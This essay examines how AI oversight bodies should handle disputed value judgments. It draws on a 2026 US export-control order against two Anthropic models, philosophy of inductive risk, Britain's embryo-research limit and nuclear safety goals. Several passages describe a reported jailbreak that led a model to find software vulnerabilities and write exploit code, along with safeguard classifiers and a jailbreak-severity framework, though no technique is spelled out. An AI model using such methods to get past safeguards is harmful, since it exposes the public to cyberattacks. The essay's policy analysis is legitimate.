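# Designing AI oversight bodies that must decide questions of disputed value

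## What AI oversight bodies decide and where values enter

An AI oversight body is a standing group that evaluates, audits, advises on or regulates frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments run some of these bodies, the industry runs others, and a few belong to a single company. Much of their work is technical. They test whether a model can help someone write malware or make a pathogen, whether its safeguards hold, and whether its developer keeps its promises. But somebody eventually has to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. Tests alone can't settle this, because the answer depends on how much risk is acceptable, who would benefit and who might be harmed. These are questions of contested value, meaning that informed people continue to disagree about what is good, fair or acceptable even when they have read the same test results.

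### The Fable 5 order

In June 2026 the US government made a decision of this kind about two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on June 9, share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards, while a small group of partners received Mythos 5, which had fewer, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter signed by its secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person anywhere in the world access to either model, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

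Lutnick relied on two provisions of export-control law. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other allows the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to demand a licence where an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence user. He used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company. Lawyers doubted that these powers applied. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and a person who types a question into Fable 5 never receives the model itself. Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says he gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary.

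The factual grounds came out piecemeal, mostly from Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same evening, said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious stake in that result, and it is also the source for the claim that the government's own testers thought the safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

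The government gave its fullest explanation in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, appeared before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He also said that the office that makes such assessments is elsewhere in the Commerce Department, and that no other department had reviewed the order because the law did not require it.

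On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations from the Mythos 5 restriction. He had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to a summary of a letter (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic's executives were meanwhile negotiating with him and other officials. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government early access to future models, staff to work beside the government's testers, and computing power for their research. Commerce lifted all the controls on June 30. In his letter to the company, Lutnick cited its pledge to "proactively deter and address security risks" (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*).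 Publicly, he said in a post on X that the department had worked with Anthropic to approve Fable 5 and "strengthen America's leadership in AI" (Gokkoyun, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026). A customer had sued over the order but dropped its claims once the order was lifted (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026), so that suit produced no ruling on whether Commerce had the power it used.

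A cabinet secretary withdrew a product from what Anthropic put at hundreds of millions of people and restored it eighteen days later. He acted by private letter both times, and the letter imposing the restriction did not explain why it was necessary. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent on June 18, even a member of Congress relied on press accounts and conversations with experts to describe what the department had done. Anthropic agreed that government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Better facts might not have ended the dispute. Outsiders cannot tell whether Commerce thought Fable 5 was more dangerous than Anthropic did, or thought it equally dangerous but was less willing to accept the risk.

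### The kinds of oversight body

Commerce acted here as a public regulator. Other bodies work on the same models with less power, or with power of another sort.

- A public regulator can forbid, license or punish by law, as BIS did in June; three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would create a dedicated one for AI, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.
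- A government evaluator tests models and reports what it finds, but cannot itself stop a release. The American one, known as CAISI during the Fable 5 affair, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives its allocation as $10 million a year.
- A scientific panel reviews evidence for the people who decide. President Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, though the panel is not purely scientific: the venture capitalist David Sacks sits on it.
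- A private auditor checks a developer's practices for a fee. Six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 agreed to hire one each by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).
- A self-regulatory organisation is a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a supervising agency. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, takes as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American securities brokers under a federal agency. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI on FINRA's pattern, as Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported, but without the government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and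 Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).
- A company-created board oversees one developer from within. Under the White House accord each signatory will aim to have an independent committee of its directors meet by January 31, 2027 to review compliance.

The accord settles who will check the companies' controls, but not how dangerous a model must be before anyone steps in. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* objects that companies still do not know "when, how, and under what justification" the government may intervene.

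### One release decision, taken apart

A decision to release or restrict a model has four parts. Separating them helps because people arguing about one often think they are arguing about another.

An oversight body starts with the evidence. For Fable 5, this was the Amazon report, Anthropic's repeat of the same tasks on other models, and the thousands of hours that the company, two governments and outside testers had spent trying to break the safeguards. The body uses the evidence to estimate the probability, p, that the model is unacceptably dangerous. It then compares p with a decision threshold and restricts the model if p is higher.

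The threshold follows from two numbers. Let L be the loss if the body releases a model that turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, and B the loss if it restricts a model that was fine. Count a correct decision as no loss. If the body releases, its expected loss is p × L, since it is wrong only when the model is dangerous. If it restricts, its expected loss is (1 − p) × B, since it is wrong only when the model is safe. Restricting is the better choice when

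p × L > (1 − p) × B.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (L + B) > B, and so the rule is to restrict when

p > B / (B + L).

Only the ratio of L to B matters, so people need to say how many times worse one mistake is than the other, but they don't have to put either loss in dollars or lives.

Two members of a body who have read the same reports and agree that p is 5% can still vote differently if they disagree about how bad each error would be. Suppose the first thinks that wrongly releasing the model would be 99 times as bad as wrongly restricting it. Her threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. With B set at 1, she expects a loss of 4.95 from release and 0.95 from restriction, so she votes to restrict. The second thinks a wrongful release would be only 4 times as bad, so his threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. He expects a loss of 0.20 from release and the same 0.95 from restriction, so he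 votes to release.

| Wrongful release is worse than wrongful restriction by a factor of | Threshold | Decision at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | release |
| 4 | 20% | release |
| 19 | 5% | indifferent |
| 99 | 1% | restrict |
| 999 | 0.1% | restrict |

More testing would help these two agree only if it pushed p below 1% or above 20%. If p stays between those values, they will keep voting against each other, however good the tests get. Because disputing an estimate sounds more respectable than disputing a colleague's values, each will also be constantly tempted to shade their estimate of p instead.

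The formula assumes that members agree on what "unacceptably dangerous" covers. A member who counts only mass casualties will get a different p from the same results than one who also counts a wave of ransomware. The formula also adds up losses without regard to who suffers them. It allows only two actions, although a real body could also release the model to trusted partners or with a stricter classifier. Nor does it account for the fact that a two-week restriction is easier to undo than the theft of a bank's records. Some people object to any weighing and hold that no benefit to customers can offset a catastrophe. Taken literally, this makes L infinite and the threshold zero. Since p is never exactly zero, no model could ever be released, so even a very cautious member needs either a finite ratio or a different kind of rule.

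Anthropic made two arguments against the order. It argued that p was low by showing that weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done. It also argued that the government's threshold was too low, whatever p might be, because the same standard applied across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. CAISI's testers could check the first argument but not the second.

### The inductive-risk argument and Jeffrey's reply

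Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can supply only p and leave the threshold to somebody with a public mandate. That division of work would be convenient if it were possible.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis outright, so a scientist who accepts one has judged that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would want far better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim is now called inductive risk, and Rudner concluded that scientists weigh it as part of doing science. An evaluator who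 writes "this model is safe to release" has also weighed this risk, as in the formula above, even if she was unaware of doing so.

Richard Jeffrey answered in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, without accepting or rejecting it, and leave whoever has to act to weigh the losses from error. He also argued that no single standard of acceptance could suit every decision a hypothesis bears on, because the consequences of error differ. In AI oversight, for example, a bank deciding whether to patch its systems this weekend and a regulator deciding whether to withdraw a model may both want to know if a jailbreak works, but they have no reason to require the same degree of certainty.

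Rudner had anticipated something like Jeffrey's view. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has already accepted, on imperfect evidence, that 5% is the right figure. A defender of Jeffrey can say that the scientist accepts no such claim and merely has that degree of confidence. This reply seems logically fair, but it is less help to someone who has to write a report.

Heather Douglas raised the more damaging objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer, she found the same trade-off well before anyone drew a conclusion. Pathologists had examined one set of rat-liver slides on several occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline. Calling a borderline slide cancerous risks a false alarm, while calling it benign risks missing a poison. Pathologists make this choice many times before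 a regulator sees the tumour count, and the count does not show which error they were more willing to risk.

Jeffrey's reply works well for some AI test results. For example, an evaluator can measure that a classifier blocks a given technique in over 99% of attempts and report that rate without saying whether it is good enough. The reply works less well for the context surrounding the number.

An evaluator with $10 million a year cannot test for everything, so someone has to choose the tests, and the evaluator's probability estimates will leave out whatever it skips. Someone also has to decide when to stop testing. Suppose testers attack a safeguard 300 times, independently, and fail every time. At the conventional 95% confidence level, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures. Whether 300 attempts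 are enough depends on what success rate would be worrying, which in turn depends on L and B.

Values also enter through the choice of baseline. The framework that Anthropic proposed after the affair for scoring the severity of jailbreaks first considers how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond tools that are already widely available. This is a sensible way to measure what one more release adds, but a series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, could score low every time while the total danger grows. Measuring against a fixed level of harm would detect that growth, but it would also blame a developer for dangers it did not create. No experiment can determine which baseline is right. The framework has three further criteria (the breadth of the gain, the ease of turning it into an attack, and how easily others could find the technique), and anyone who combines the four scores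 into one must also decide how much weight to give each.

Values also enter through wording. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into minor, narrow harmful and universal, and describes the Amazon technique as a borderline matter of routine defensive work. An official worried about foreign intelligence services could have read the same transcripts and chosen a different adjective, which matters because busy decision-makers tend to remember the adjective.

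The engineering also involves inductive risk, and Anthropic was open about it. It deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones, and the new classifier that satisfied the government flags more innocent coding work than the old one did. A company made this choice between two errors under pressure from an official, and the burden fell on programmers whose harmless requests the classifier now blocks.

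Jeffrey's division of labour is worth pursuing, but an evaluator can only approximate it. She can report rates along with the number of attempts behind them, say which baseline she used, show how the result changes if borderline cases are classified the other way, and leave the word "safe" out of the summary. This makes much of the value judgement visible to others, but she, or whoever instructs her, still chooses what to test.

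### The main value disputes in frontier AI

The ratio of L to B packs several disagreements into one number. Five of them keep coming back.

The most basic question is how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. Every release carries some risk. Anthropic says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer, and its rivals' models have the same weakness. Someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable, whether or not they give a number. People who expect AI to cure diseases or speed up science count delay as a serious loss and so would accept more risk. Others think that a large enough disaster would wipe out those gains along with everything else.

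Present harms compete with future ones for attention and money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration's framing of model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The dispute lasts because both sides make a true point. Those harms are already happening to identifiable people, while society can correct a biased hiring tool after the fact but not an engineered pandemic.

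The conflict between openness and control is sharpest for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. Once a model is published this way, nobody can recall it. Thomas would let American firms deploy only open-weight models that a supervisor had tested and registered, and would require each deployer to attest, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards. Supporters of openness answer that such rules leave a powerful technology in the hands of a few companies and the officials who license them. Closed models raise a milder form of the problem, because the ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Mythos 5 had gone only to trusted partners for defensive work, so switching it off took a tool away from defenders.

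Who bears the risk is a separate question from how large it is. The June order set its restrictions by nationality, and the first exemptions went to US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Axios noted that allied countries lost cyber capabilities in the meantime. A body that answers to American voters may find this proper, but a hospital in Toronto faces the same attackers and has no vote. The developer collects the revenue from a release, while much of the damage from a bad one would fall on people who are not its customers.

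The last dispute concerns the political neutrality of models. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, but it is hard to say what would satisfy that order. A model might give each party's view equal space, decline to take sides, or follow the best evidence even when one party rejects it. These policies lead to different answers about vaccines or election fraud, and choosing among them is itself political. An evaluator can measure how often a model sides with each party, but calling the result biased requires a standard of neutrality that the measurement doesn't provide.

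### Deliberation, bargaining and counting votes

When members disagree about values, they have three ways to reach a decision. One is deliberation, in which they exchange reasons that may change their views and therefore their thresholds. The member with the 1% threshold might explain that hospitals could not recover from the attack she fears, and her colleague might realise that he had pictured only stolen credit cards and raise his L. Or he might persuade her that she had forgotten the defenders who would lose the tool.

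In bargaining, the parties keep their views, but each gives something up to get something else. For example, one side accepts a stricter classifier and the other accepts the release. The Fable 5 talks involved some deliberation, since Anthropic and the government reviewed the Amazon evidence together. But from what is public, the outcome looks more like a bargain, because Anthropic offered a new classifier and a list of commitments, and the department lifted its controls.

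A body can decide by majority vote without its members persuading each other or bargaining. For example, if five members with thresholds of 1%, 3%, 8%, 20% and 50% all put p at 5%, the two with thresholds below 5% vote to restrict the model and the other three vote to release it, so it is released. If a member with a threshold of 4% replaced the one at 8%, the body would restrict the same model on the same evidence.

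## Dividing the value question from the technical question

When members agree on the evidence but disagree about the threshold, an obvious remedy is to have someone else set it. A legislature, or another body with a public mandate, decides how much risk is acceptable, and a technical agency then determines whether a particular product exceeds that level. Speed limits work this way. Police check whether drivers exceed the limit, but they aren't expected to judge how many deaths faster travel is worth.

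Dividing the value question from the technical question is the most common design for handling disputed values. It requires assigning four jobs: framing the question, setting the limit, measuring, and deciding the cases that the limit doesn't clearly cover. Britain divided these jobs for research on human embryos, a subject on which people disagreed very deeply, and the arrangement has lasted more than thirty years.

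### The Warnock Committee

The first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in 1978. IVF allowed human embryos to exist in a laboratory dish, and no British law governed their use. In July 1982 the government appointed a committee of sixteen under the philosopher Mary Warnock. It included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a professor of theology and a leading mammalian embryologist. The Department of Health and Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) set out the committee's conclusions.

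The committee asked how it is right to treat an embryo. Most people ask instead when life begins, which the committee thought looked like a question of fact but was a mixture of fact and moral judgment. Even the three members who wanted to ban embryo research agreed that science could not determine when a person begins.

Biology did not supply a limit either. Development is continuous, and the committee could find no single stage after which an embryo obviously should not be kept alive in the laboratory. It still held that "some precise decision must be taken", because the public was anxious. Witnesses had proposed limits all over the first month:

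- the start of implantation in the womb, at about day 6
- the end of implantation, at about days 11 to 13 (the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Physicians)
- day 14 (the British Medical Association)
- day 17, when early neural development begins (the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists)
- days 22 to 23, when the neural tube begins to close, less a few days to be sure that the embryo could not feel pain.

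The committee set the limit for embryo research at fourteen days. At about day 15 a ridge of cells called the primitive streak appears, which marks the start of the embryo's individual development. It is also the last stage at which one embryo can become identical twins. These facts are a good reason to draw the line there if you already think individuality is what matters. People who think pain matters would draw it later, and people who think fertilisation matters would allow no research.

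Three members, Madeline Carriline, John Marshall and Jean Walker, took that last position, arguing that it is wrong to create something with the potential to become a person and then deliberately destroy it. They also predicted that any limit would erode. Four others (Scott Baker, A. O. Dyson, N. Edwards and Wendy Greengross) accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but not the creation of embryos for research. All seven opposed creating embryos for research, so the recommendation to permit it passed by nine to seven. Greengross and David Davies also dissented on surrogacy. The report printed all three signed dissents.

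The committee proposed dividing the work between Parliament and a new statutory authority. Parliament would write the fourteen-day limit into criminal law and decide whether scientists could create embryos for research, which the committee thought too important to leave to a licensing body's discretion. The authority, with a lay chair, would license each project, inspect laboratories and report to Parliament every year. Applicants would have to explain why they could not reach the same result without human embryos.

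Parliament took six years to act. The Lords debated the report in October 1984 (Hansard, 1984). In 1985 a bill to ban embryo research won a large majority in a Commons vote but ran out of time. The government later drafted two clauses, one banning research and one permitting it, and gave members a free vote. In April 1990 the Commons voted to permit research by 364 to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 set the limit at fourteen days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. It also listed the purposes that could justify research and created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to license research.

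### Why the line held

BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes Warnock's simple explanation for the limit, that "everyone can count up to 14". An inspector with no opinion about the moral status of embryos can check a laboratory's records for compliance, and so can a scientist who thinks the rule is silly. A rule against research on embryos "with significant moral status" would have reopened the argument about moral status at every inspection. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* (2025), a commentary in the Hastings Center Report, also credits the rule's clarity and stability, and the public trust it fostered.

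The procedure probably helped too. The losing side argued its case in print and then in Parliament, and voters could remove the people who made the final choice.

But the rule also had an advantage unrelated to its design. For a quarter of a century, nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for close to fourteen days, so the limit gave opponents of embryo research a real prohibition while hardly restricting researchers. Only in 2016 did two teams reach twelve or thirteen days, and they stopped because of the rule. The years since then are a better test of the rule, because before 2016 researchers couldn't have broken it anyway.

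The limit has come under considerable pressure since then. The International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer embryo culture from its list of prohibited work in 2021. In late 2024 the British regulator, the HFEA, asked for a longer limit, which was 28 days according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. It argued that later embryos could yield valuable information, but said any new limit was for Parliament to decide. BBC Science Focus has reported a study in which the public largely backed an extension. Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue*, part of a review of the rule, still treated the choice as open in December 2026. Scientists can also now build embryo-like structures from stem cells without fertilisation, so a limit counted in days has no clear starting point for them.

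The dissenters' prediction of erosion has therefore come half true. People are pushing against the limit, as the dissenters expected, but Parliament has not moved it in more than three decades. The other dispute, over creating embryos for research, has lasted longer elsewhere. In the Netherlands, which kept the fourteen-day limit, the Senate voted 38 to 35 on November 10, 2026, to allow it, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026).

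### Where the value judgments return

Even in this unusually clean case, Parliament did not make all the value judgments. Some came before it voted and others came afterwards.

Whoever sets a committee's scope also decides which inconsistencies its recommendations can leave in place. Ministers left abortion and contraception out of this committee's terms of reference. The committee found it "totally illogical" to put strict controls on very early embryos while more advanced aborted ones had weaker protection, but it could only suggest that someone look into this urgently.

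Setting the limit is the openly political step, and here the division of labour works as intended. The division is much less clear when a legislature sets the limit in words. *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* (Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras, 2026) cites the US Clean Air Act, which it describes as telling the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to pursue public health and leaving it to weigh health against economic cost. But the Supreme Court held in 2001 that the EPA may not consider cost when setting the main national air-quality standards. It must protect health with "an adequate margin of safety". Scientists have found no level of fine soot that is clearly harmless, so only zero would be safe, and reaching zero would shut down much of the economy. The agency therefore has to pick a number above zero and explain why the deaths it expects below that number don't make the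 margin inadequate. This is still a trade-off, but the agency cannot describe it candidly.

In the embryo case, measurement can mostly be left to technicians, although someone had to decide that time in a freezer doesn't count towards the fourteen days. With air pollution, the agency has to choose where to put the monitors and over what period to average the readings, and these choices partly determine whom the standard protects. An annual average from a monitor in a park can meet the standard while a family beside a motorway breathes much worse air.

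Borderline cases also raise questions of value. The HFEA may license a project only if it is satisfied that using embryos is necessary. Suppose that mouse embryos would answer a scientist's question less reliably than human ones. Whether human embryos are then "necessary" depends on how much reliability we should give up to spare them, which is a small version of the question Parliament thought it had settled. The Warnock Committee knowingly left judgements of this kind to the licensing body. It rejected routine drug testing on embryos, but said that very small-scale testing might be justifiable in particular circumstances, which the licensing body would have to identify.

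The division is still useful. Parliament settled the largest dispute itself and left the regulator to decide smaller ones within a fixed limit. An HFEA member who privately favours a 28-day limit on embryo research still cannot license research beyond day 14.

### Two numbers for acceptable risk

Frontier AI needs something closer to a limit on the probability of disaster than to the time limit that embryo research needed. Nuclear regulators have written such probability limits since the 1980s.

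After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agreed to say how safe a reactor should be. It held workshops, published a draft, tried it out for two years and issued its final policy statement, *Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants*, in 1986. The commissioners first set a qualitative goal that people living near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk" to life and health. They then defined "significant" numerically. A neighbour's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents that Americans generally face. Cancer deaths nearby caused by the plant should not exceed 0.1% of cancer deaths from other causes.

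About 5 Americans in 10,000 died in accidents each year, and 0.1% of that is 5 in 10 million, or 1 in 2 million. About 2 in 1,000 died of cancer each year, and 0.1% of that is 1 in 500,000.

The British numbers came out of a public planning inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the inquiry, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish its view of tolerable risk so that the public could argue with it. The HSE did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988, revised in 1992) and extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The HSE treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year to a member of the public as intolerable whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances, and a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, an operator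 must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth.

| | NRC safety goals | HSE tolerability limits |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for a member of the public | none stated | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Upper limit for a worker | none stated | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Level treated as very low | 1 in 2 million a year (accident), 1 in 500,000 (cancer) | 1 in a million a year |
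| Large accidents | a large release less than once in a million reactor-years (proposed guideline) | 50 or more deaths at most once in 5,000 years |
| Status | a goal, not a licensing requirement | guidance on a legal duty to reduce risk |

The two agencies roughly agreed on what level of risk is negligible. Above that level, the HSE tells an operator how much effort to keep putting into reducing risk, while the NRC's goals only set a target.

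Both agencies also reasoned from risks that people already ran. The HSE took its limit for workers from the most dangerous ordinary jobs and made the limit for the public ten times stricter. This gives the limits some basis, but a fisherman who needs the wages has not agreed that a risk of 1 in 1,000 is fine. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that people accept an option in light of its benefits and the alternatives, never a level of risk on its own.

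What the agencies counted matters as much as the numbers. The NRC's two health objectives cover deaths among people near the plant. The 2011 Fukushima accident would look good by that measure because radiation killed almost nobody, but it forced more than 100,000 people from their homes.

A limit on each person's risk would also give odd results for AI, because a widely used model can put the whole country at risk. If 3,000 people live near a reactor and each faces a 1 in 2 million risk of death per year, one death is expected about every 670 years. Applied to 340 million Americans, the same limit permits 170 expected deaths a year, which could take the form of one disaster each century that kills 17,000 people. Accepting the reactor's risk does not imply accepting a risk on that scale. A legislature borrowing from nuclear safety would do better to start from the HSE's limit on large accidents.

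### Who sets the limit for frontier AI

European Union legislators decided which models deserve the closest attention but not how safe those models must be. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) explains that the European Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission can adjust the thresholds, and developers can contest a classification.

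The compute threshold is AI's nearest equivalent to the fourteen-day limit, since anyone with the training records can count operations. But it is a poor measure of danger. Novelli and colleagues thought in 2024 that it was going out of date because smaller models were becoming more capable. Crossing it also only triggers further duties, so a model above the threshold may still be sold if its developer handles the risk properly.

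The European Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and developers may sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to write down their own criteria for accepting risk. They must define measurable risk tiers based at least partly on what a model can do, justify them, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. The Commission's AI Office sees their reasoning, but the Code does not specify an acceptable probability of harm or number of deaths. The Commission has therefore specified how companies must set and justify a limit on risk, while each company chooses the limit. In the UK, by contrast, Parliament set the 14-day limit on embryo research itself instead of letting each laboratory choose and justify its own.

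Developers' frameworks mostly describe dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reached the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to such harm and the "Critical" level if it could open new ones. Safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal group advised on whether they did, and the company's leadership decided. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so the risk it would impose on the public depended partly on what its competitors would impose. Some would call this realistic, since holding back alone may not make anyone safer.

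In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections. Its policy at the time required them for a model that could "significantly" help people with a basic technical background make weapons of mass destruction. The company could not establish whether Claude Opus 4 had reached that level, but it applied the protections anyway because it could not rule the possibility out. I suspect most outsiders would have approved of this cautious choice, but the policy's capability threshold did not require it. Another company with the same results and the same policy wording could have resolved the doubt the other way.

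American legislators have defined catastrophic harm more precisely than the acceptable chance of it. Under California's 2025 law on frontier AI, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The law requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for such risks, but it does not set a threshold itself.

### The science court

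A public body that set the limit would still need facts that both sides trusted. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a way to get them in *Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment* (1967), and in 1976 a presidential task force worked out the details of what became known as the science court.

The court would hear policy disputes that depend on technical questions. Advocates for each side would list the factual claims they relied on, and each could accept or challenge the other's. Accepted claims would go into the record. Advocates would argue over the rest and cross-examine each other before scientist-judges, drawn from neighbouring fields so that they understood the subject but had no stake in it. The judges would publish what they believed the facts to be and how uncertain they were, but would make no recommendations. Elected officials would use the findings to make the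 decision.

Cross-examination is an effective way to expose hidden assumptions, and an evaluator who had to defend her choice of tests against a hostile expert would probably choose them more carefully. The critics objected that the court's jurisdiction depended on separating facts from values, when the disputes themselves mixed the two.

One difficulty was that many apparently factual questions cannot be answered in practice. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg calculated that it would take about 8 billion mice to test directly whether a very low dose of radiation raises their mutation rate by half a percent. Judges could extrapolate from higher doses, but several curves fit the data and imply different numbers of deaths. Choosing a cautious curve involves the same judgment about inductive risk that Douglas found in the rat-liver slides. The court should report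 that nobody knows, as Kantrowitz's defenders could argue, but the official who receives that finding still needs a rule for acting without an answer, and the court would not have addressed that disputed question.

The other difficulty with science courts was deciding which questions they should hear. In the late 1970s, farmers in Minnesota were fighting a high-voltage power line across their land, and the governor offered them a science court. The electricity companies were willing to argue about health effects, but the farmers also wanted to argue about whether anyone needed the line and why it should cross their land. The two sides never agreed on terms, and the court never sat. A ruling that the line was harmless might have been correct, but it would have made the farmers' main complaint look like superstition.

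### Richardson on agencies and ends

The philosopher Henry Richardson argued more generally in *Democratic Autonomy* (2002) that agencies have to help decide the ends of policy as well as the means. The legislature is usually thought to choose the ends, but Richardson pointed out that the ends it gives agencies are vague and often conflict. Before an agency can look for a means to "adequate" safety, it has to decide what adequate safety would consist of. He called this specifying the end. The agency adds detail about what, for whom, when and how far, and achieving the detailed version must still count as achieving the original.

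The NRC's safety goals fit the description well. The commissioners translated "no significant additional risk" into 0.1% of background deaths within a certain distance of a plant. Nobody could deduce that figure from the phrase, and 1% would also have been a possible reading. But the commissioners could not choose just any figure, because a plant that doubled its neighbours' risk of death would plainly fail the original goal.

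Richardson argued that cost-benefit analysis doesn't remove the problem, because it adds up people's existing preferences as if they were fixed, while people who reason together often revise what they want. If officials specify ends by themselves, citizens live under purposes that others chose for them, which he regarded as a form of domination. If officials can't avoid specifying ends, he thought they should do it in public, let affected people contest their choices, and give reasons that answer their objections. He saw promise in rule-making where an agency negotiates a draft with the affected groups before publishing it for comment.

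Critics could object that this turns an unelected agency into a second legislature. The US Supreme Court has been moving in the opposite direction, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a line of cases requiring Congress to authorise major policy choices in clear terms. Requiring this seems right for the largest choices, and the fourteen-day rule shows that a legislature can make them. But Congress is not going to vote on where to place air monitors or how many attempts a jailbreak test should include, so somebody in an agency will decide these details, whether or not the public sees it.

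The time and effort required are a more serious worry. Caputo notes that the EPA's latest revision of its standard for fine soot took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble to change one number. A frontier model can be obsolete before such a process ends. Hofweber and colleagues propose speeding this up with AI agents that each represent a group of stakeholders and combine their preferences into a recommendation. Nobody has built this for regulation, and their own example shows that it would not remove the value question. In a simple vote on where to put several polluting power plants, the majority puts them all in one neighbourhood. Weighting the votes by how badly each person would suffer may spread the plants out, but someone has to choose the weighting first.

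The sensible compromise is to reserve the slow procedure for specifications that remain in use longer than any one model, such as the baseline, the harms that count and the rule for inconclusive results.

### From "no unreasonable catastrophic risk" to a test result

A legislature might forbid the release of any model that poses an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and tell an evaluator to enforce this. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, barring developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor signed the bill only on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's disclosure law.

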